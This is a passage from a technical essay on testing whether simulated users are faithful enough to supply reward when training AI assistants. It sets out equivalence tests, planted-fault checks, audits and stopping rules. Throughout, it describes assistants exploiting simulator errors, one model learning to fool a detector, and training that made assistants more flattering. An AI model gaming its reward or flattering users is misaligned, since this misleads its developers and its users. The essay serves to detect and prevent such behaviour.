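Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change what the assistant learns, so a correction has to differ between replies to affect training. A developer could train a model to predict the simulator's error from features such as length and tone, and subtract the prediction from each reward. But the assistant can then exploit errors in the correction, which is reliable only for the kinds of replies that people have rated. It's safer to use these methods to estimate b for each saved version of the assistant, and to stop training when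 b has changed by more than the margin.

### Testing the tests with planted defects

A simulator's pass means little if a faulty simulator would also have passed. In the 2026 study of planted faults, Zhou and colleagues counted a fault as detected if any of a method's measures reliably scored the faulty simulator below an ordinary one on the same sessions. Detection was much harder when only some of the sessions were faulty, even for the researchers' own methods. The score ranked an ordinary set of sessions above a faulty one 99% of the time when every session with the targeted assistants involved favouritism, but only 55% of the time when a tenth of them did. Guessing would give 50%.

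When the researchers made simulated users stop too early, the simulator looked slightly better. Simulated users normally talked for longer than real ones, so this fault brought their behaviour as a group closer to that of real users. A separate measure of whether each user kept to their requirements detected the fault.

The researchers also found faults they hadn't planted. In one case, a user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One assistant delivered image files, another gave only instructions for creating them elsewhere, and the simulated user called both "perfect". A simulated user that rates both the same would give an assistant no more reward for making the images than for explaining how to make them.

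To test a simulator as a reward source, the developer should plant the fault and then train a copy of the assistant against the faulty simulator. Suppose the fault adds a full point to the one reply in ten that praises the user's patience. On ordinary replies this raises the average by only 0.10 points, and if it goes into D, the faulty simulator still has about a 40% chance of passing with 520 people per version. Once training has led the assistant to include the praise in every reply, the average error is a full point and the simulator should almost always fail. If it still passes, the trial training run was too short or the test is too weak.

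A test that every simulator fails is also useless. To check that the test isn't too strict, the developer can run it with a second group of people in place of the simulator, and they should pass. Because this group's ratings are noisy too, each group needs about twice as many people for the same chance of passing.

### A decision rule

1. Before collecting any ratings, set the margin at the smallest gain worth acting on.
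2. Train a copy of the assistant on the simulated ratings and save several versions. Add a version that gives the optimized replies from the search for exploits.
3. Have new people use and rate the original and each of these versions.
4. Require the simulator to pass an equivalence test on every version against the original, both overall and for each important group of users.
5. Include at least one comparison in which people's ratings change by clearly more than the margin.
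6. Repeat the procedure with planted faults, and trust the result only if the faulty simulators fail.
7. In the real training run, go no further than the last version that passed. To continue, collect new human ratings.

Requiring every comparison to pass makes a good simulator more likely to fail. If each of five comparisons had an independent 80% chance of passing, all five would pass only about a third of the time. The requirement doesn't make a bad simulator more likely to pass, so step 4 needs no correction for multiple tests.

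Two versions that each pass against the original could still differ from each other in b by nearly 0.40 points. A developer who plans to choose between versions by their simulated ratings should therefore also compare the versions directly with each other, or halve the margin, which takes four times as many people.

At the rate Kirk and colleagues paid, paying 520 people would cost about £5,400, so testing five versions and the original would cost about £32,000 before fees. Getting separate results for several groups of users would multiply that cost. This is a lot for a small team, but probably not for a company that will train on hundreds of thousands of simulated ratings.

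### Standards for different uses

| Use of the simulator | What it has to get right | What limits the damage from errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring ideas | Which changes are more likely than average to help | People test the promising ideas |
| Ranking finished assistants | Differences in average rating that are large enough to matter | The assistants don't change in response to the ratings |
| Supplying reward | Human ratings of every policy that training can reach, apart from a constant | Nothing, unless people test the result |

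Exploring ideas requires the least fidelity, but a simulator can still have too little. Hullman and colleagues report that in Cui, Li and Zhou's replication of 156 experiments, language models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people. Suppose that 10 of 100 ideas would improve an assistant, and a simulator flags 8 of those 10 but also 83% of the other 90. The developer then has about 83 ideas to test with people, and only 8 of them work, about as many as in a random 83. Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect may work better than choosing those with significant effects.

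A simulator can rank finished assistants correctly as long as b differs less between them than quality does. Zhou and colleagues had six simulators rank nine assistants and compared the results with a ranking based on real users' reactions, which a language model had labelled. The simulator that agreed most with this ranking put 30 of the 36 pairs in the same order. The one with the highest overall score in the study matched on only 26, so a developer should choose a simulator by the measure that fits its use. Ranking assistants accurately isn't enough to make a simulator a good source of reward. In PRISM-X, simulated users nearly reproduced people's overall ranking of four assistants but were poor at predicting which one a given person preferred.

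There seems to be no accepted threshold for using a simulated rater as reward. Calderon and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were no established criteria even for the simpler decision of replacing human annotators with a model. The cut-offs in use are mostly conventions. They chose to require wins against half of the annotators, and recommend a stricter rule when the stakes are high. For the survey experiments, Shao and colleagues used a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, based on a traditional definition of a small effect. Zhou and colleagues score simulators from 0 to 100 but warn that a score isn't the probability that a simulator is faithful. Developers who say their simulator is accurate enough to train on should therefore publish the margin they used, why they chose it, and the most heavily trained version of the model on which they tested the simulator.

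## Testing the trained assistant with people

Users interact with the assistant, not the simulator that helped train it, and a more faithful simulator doesn't guarantee a better assistant. Naous and colleagues, for instance, trained a better simulated rater, but it made hardly any difference to their assistant.

To find out what a simulator contributed, a developer can train two assistants with different simulators and keep everything else the same, including the starting model, training algorithm and number of updates. New people then talk to both assistants in random order, without knowing which is which. These people's messages and ratings should not have been used to build the simulators or choose which version to test. The trial should also include the assistant as it was before training, because otherwise a preference for one trained assistant could mean either that its training helped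 or that the other's did harm.

### Role-playing and fine-tuned simulators

Suh and colleagues ran a trial of this kind, building their main simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One followed instructions to play a user, and another was fine-tuned on the users' side of about 269,000 real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They then used each simulator to train a copy of the same small assistant in roughly 100,000 simulated conversations. The same two judge models always provided the reward, so the trial tested the user messages the simulators wrote but did not test their ratings.

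Each of the 283 participants wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, on a subject they picked from a list. In each of at least five rounds, they saw replies from two of the assistants side by side, in shuffled positions, then chose the better one and explained why. The conversation continued from the chosen reply. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants.

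The table shows their choices alongside the judge models' scores, which range from 0 to 100. The "unseen simulator" is a second fine-tuned simulator that was not used in training.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with an unseen simulator | How often people preferred it to the original (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% (46.5 to 54.9) |
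| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% (54.3 to 61.8) |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people noticed no clear improvement. In direct comparisons, people preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to this one 57.3% of the time (53.4 to 61.1). A test with the role-playing simulator would have missed this difference, because the two assistants scored almost the same with it.

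Participants often described the preferred assistant as more personal and better at keeping track of the conversation, though they sometimes found its replies too long. They found the other assistant thorough but stiff, with replies full of bullet points.

The trial has some limits. Both assistants always continued from the reply the participant had chosen, so neither conducted a whole conversation alone. An assistant that asked a useful question got credit for it only if the participant preferred the question to the other assistant's draft. The human comparison rests on one training run per simulator, and the intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Every participant did a writing task, and on a separate benchmark the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest for creative writing and too small to detect for maths and coding.

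That benchmark also provides the best evidence on whether more realism helps, since people tried assistants from only two simulators. It contains 1,024 real conversations, each ending with a user's message. Each assistant wrote the next reply, and three language models checked that reply against a list of requirements.

| How the assistant was trained | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Original, no further training | 51.1% |
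| Role-playing simulator | 53.6% |
| The same, but real users wrote the opening messages | 56.6% |
| The same, with randomly chosen personas such as an impatient user | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned simulator built from a 32-billion-parameter model | 64.8% |
| No simulator: single replies to real conversations | 61.0% |

More realistic simulators produced better assistants by this measure. Using a larger model helped the fine-tuned simulator but made no significant difference to the role-playing one.

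The last row somewhat weakens the case for simulation. An assistant that practised writing single replies to stored conversations, with the same judges, did about as well as the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator. The benchmark favours the single-reply assistant because it tests the task that assistant had practised, and the assistant did worse when simulated users held whole conversations with it. People never tried it, so a developer should include such an assistant in the human trial. If people like it as much as the simulator-trained one, the simulator has added expense without benefit.

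### Customers who learn their story as they go

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller trial in customer service. The researchers trained two copies of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model to imitate successful conversations with simulated customers. One copy learned only from a benchmark's default customers, who are cooperative and forthcoming. The other learned from a mixture that included customers with more varied habits, such as sending fragments or withholding an order number. Both copies received the same amount of data and training. Because they learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, they had little chance to discover exploits, so the trial can't show how well the varied customers would resist exploitation under stronger optimization.

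Testing the two assistants with people was difficult because the benchmark's tasks are full of detail. A person who gets the whole script at once tends to paste it into the first message. Chopra and colleagues therefore revealed it gradually:

1. The participant began with a name and a short list of goals, such as exchanging a pair of shoes and checking a balance.
2. After the assistant's replies, a language model offered two suggestion cards. One moved the task forward, for instance by giving the postcode that the assistant had asked for. The other suggested doubting, withholding or pushing back.
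3. Details such as order numbers appeared only when the assistant asked for them.
4. A running summary reminded participants what they had already disclosed.

Participants could ignore the cards, and they always typed their own messages. Thirty-six people completed 239 chats on 30 retail and airline tasks, 116 with one assistant and 123 with the other. They did not know which assistant they were using.

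| | Trained on default customers | Trained on the mixture | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 29.5% | 36.4% | +6.9 (−5.0 to 18.8) |
| Participant thought it was completed | 56.0% | 62.6% | +6.6 (−5.8 to 19.0) |
| Assistant took an unwanted action | 18.6% | 10.2% | −8.4 (−17.3 to 0.5) |

The paper's headline improvement of 23% is relative (36.4 against 29.5). The paper gives no intervals for the trial, so those in the table are rough calculations that treat the chats as independent. All three results favour the varied customers, but each interval includes zero. The trial would have needed about 720 chats with each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference in completed tasks.

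They also report that varied training doubled the odds of success (odds ratio 2.06) when they compared chats on the same task. The raw percentages give a ratio of only 1.37. Comparing within tasks is sensible because some tasks are much harder than others, but each assistant had only about four chats per task, so the 2.06 estimate is fragile.

Another problem is that the resistant cards described much the same behaviour as the varied simulated customers, so they may have led people to act like the kind of customer that only one of the assistants had practised with. Running part of the trial without these cards would show how much this matters.

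Both assistants completed 65 to 75% of held-out tasks with the benchmark's default simulated customers, but only about half as many with people. Participants thought far more tasks had succeeded than really had, so a reward based on their impressions would have had the same fault as the false flight confirmation.

### Transfer to other simulators

Phan and colleagues tested transfer on a larger scale, but with simulated users. They first trained a user simulator, MIMESIS, on human conversations and on 13 awkward habits of real users, such as judging an answer by a standard they never mentioned. They then trained two assistants with reinforcement learning, one with MIMESIS as the user and the other with GPT-5.5. The final test covered eight kinds of task and used nine other language models as users.

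The assistant trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 compared with 26.1. In a further method, another model turned the simulated user's private thoughts and next message into coaching notes on the assistant's replies. This raised the average to 31.1.

This is good evidence that the assistant learned more than the quirks of one simulator. But none of the nine users was a person, and they weren't fully independent of MIMESIS either. One of them, the 8-billion-parameter ODYSSIM model, learned from much the same collection of conversations. (The gains were similar with commercial models, so shared data can't be the whole explanation.)

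The trial by Suh and colleagues shows why success with an unfamiliar simulator isn't enough. Their assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored 12 points above the original when a simulator not used in training played the user, yet people had no clear preference between the two. The assistant may have learned to score well with the judge models, which supplied both the reward and the test scores. The writing tasks may also have suited it badly. MIMESIS partly avoids the risk from judge models by using the tasks' own scoring, so its gains may carry over better to people. A blind comparison of its two assistants with a few hundred people would show whether they do.

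### Human audits during training

A trial with people at the end of training can show that something went wrong, but by then the developer has paid for the whole run. Suh and colleagues checked their assistants every 20 updates and kept a version from about the point where the simulated score levelled off. This is a reasonable way to save computing time, but people's ratings may peak long before the simulated score does.

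An audit has people rate the assistant while training is still under way:

1. The developer pauses training at fixed intervals and saves the current version.
2. About 260 new people each hold a fresh conversation with this version and another with the original, in random order, and rate both.
3. Simulated users do the same.
4. The developer plots the human gain over the original against the simulated gain, with one point for each audit.

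People need to have new conversations with the trained assistant, because ratings of old transcripts or of chats with simulated users would not reveal any problem that appears only when people write the messages.

If the simulator were perfect, the points would lie on a diagonal line, apart from noise. A straight but shallower line means the simulator exaggerates every gain by the same factor, which does little harm. A line that rises at first and then flattens or falls indicates overoptimization.

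Suppose that a developer audits every 50 updates. The margin is 0.20 points, and the ratings have the same spread and correlation as in the earlier calculations:

| Updates | Simulated gain | Human gain | Difference (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) |
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 (0.29 to 0.51) |

By the third audit, the simulated score has risen by 0.5 and the human score by only 0.1. Someone watching only the simulated score would see steady progress. The interval for the difference is now entirely above the margin, so the developer should stop training, go back to the version from update 100 and compare its replies with the later ones to find out what changed. Dividing future simulated gains by five wouldn't correct the problem, because the two scores nearly agreed until update 100.

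Audits should be frequent enough to catch an exploit before it becomes dominant. In Gul and colleagues' experiment, a simulator learned to fool a fixed detector completely within 75 updates, so an audit every 100 updates would have come too late. At the rate Kirk and colleagues paid, each audit would cost about £2,700 before fees, so six audits in a run of 300 updates would cost about £16,000.

### A stopping rule set in advance

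After months of work on a training run, a team will be tempted to explain away a bad audit. It's easier to agree on the response before anyone has seen a result. One possible rule is:

- continue if the whole interval for the difference lies within the margin
- stop if the whole interval lies outside it, or if people rate the new version clearly lower than the original
- otherwise recruit more people before training any further

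The third case matters because an audit can be inconclusive. With 260 people, even a perfect simulator would fail to pass about one audit in five, so stopping at every inconclusive result would end most good runs early. Treating an inconclusive result as a pass would be worse. The developer should limit how many people it will add and stop if the result is still unclear at that limit. Otherwise, it could keep recruiting until chance produces a pass.

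Repeated testing can produce false successes too. Suppose training has had no effect on users, and the developer plans to release the first version that people rate significantly higher than the original. Each audit has a 2.5% chance of a false success. With ten independent audits, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

Choosing the version with the best audit has a similar effect. In the example, the human gain of 0.30 at update 100 is probably a little too high, because the developer picked that version partly for its good result. The final blind trial therefore needs people who did not take part in any of the audits.

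Audit conversations can also improve the simulator. Suh and colleagues suggest collecting conversations with the updated assistant and retraining the simulator on them, so that it learns how people respond to the assistant's new behaviour. They also suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and simulating only the next few turns, which gives errors less time to build up. However, an assistant trained on only the next turn or two may never learn that a clarifying question helps later in the conversation.

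### When to validate again

The result of a successful trial applies only to the assistant, simulator and user population tested. If the developer changes the starting model or lets the assistant issue refunds, training can produce behaviour that no panel has rated.

Changes to the simulator can be less obvious. A provider may update the underlying model without changing its name, and even a new randomness setting can matter, as it did in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues. The developer can have the simulator rate a fixed set of conversations again from time to time. If the ratings shift, the simulator has changed. This quick check can miss changes, though, because the simulator may rate the old conversations the same way but behave differently with new replies.

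After a change to the assistant or the simulator, the developer should repeat the trial training run and its human ratings, because either change can alter the result of training. If only the users have changed, the assistant may not need retraining. A panel of the new users can compare the trained assistant with the original to check whether the gain still holds.

Suh and colleagues partly tested whether a trained assistant still does well when its users change. They had fine-tuned their main simulator on conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They then tested the assistants with a second simulator, unseen in training, that had learned from a different period, mostly from conversations with newer assistants. The assistant trained with the main simulator scored about the same with both (82.5 and 82.8), while the one trained with role-played personas fell from 80.3 to 76.8. This suggests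 that an assistant trained with realistic users can still do well after some change in how people chat. But both sets of users were simulated, and all the conversations were in English, so a developer launching in another language still needs a new panel.

### Following wellbeing for weeks

Participants in both human trials judged the assistants during the conversation or right after it. People can tell that quickly whether a blog post is good, but not whether an assistant is good for someone who confides in it every evening, because some effects build up only through repeated use.

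A simulated user can't replace this follow-up because the simulation ends with the conversation, usually after five or ten turns. A developer can have the model predict how the person would feel a month later, but checking that prediction requires following real people for a month.

The studies by Kirk and colleagues and by Meta give reasons to test the trained assistant with people, since training on people's reactions made assistants more flattering in one study and more effusive in the other. Neither study established whether people were better or worse off weeks later.

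A proper test would randomly assign each person to one assistant for several weeks. Giving everybody both assistants, as in an audit, wouldn't work well because the effects of the first could carry over into their time with the second. The developer would choose the main outcome in advance, and measure outcomes such as loneliness, sleep and time spent with friends before and after the test.

Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 392 people per group. If people's scores before and after the trial correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score reduces the number to about 200. If 28% drop out, as in the two-week interview study, the developer should recruit about 278 per group, and more for a longer trial. The developer should also compare who drops out of each group.

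A group's average outcome can hide serious harm to a few vulnerable people, just as a panel's average rating can. The developer should therefore count how many people in each group got much worse, and someone outside the training team should review those cases and have the authority to stop the trial.

Waiting several weeks at every audit would make training too slow. A more practical plan is to use immediate ratings during training and run the longer trial on the version chosen for release, before most users receive it.
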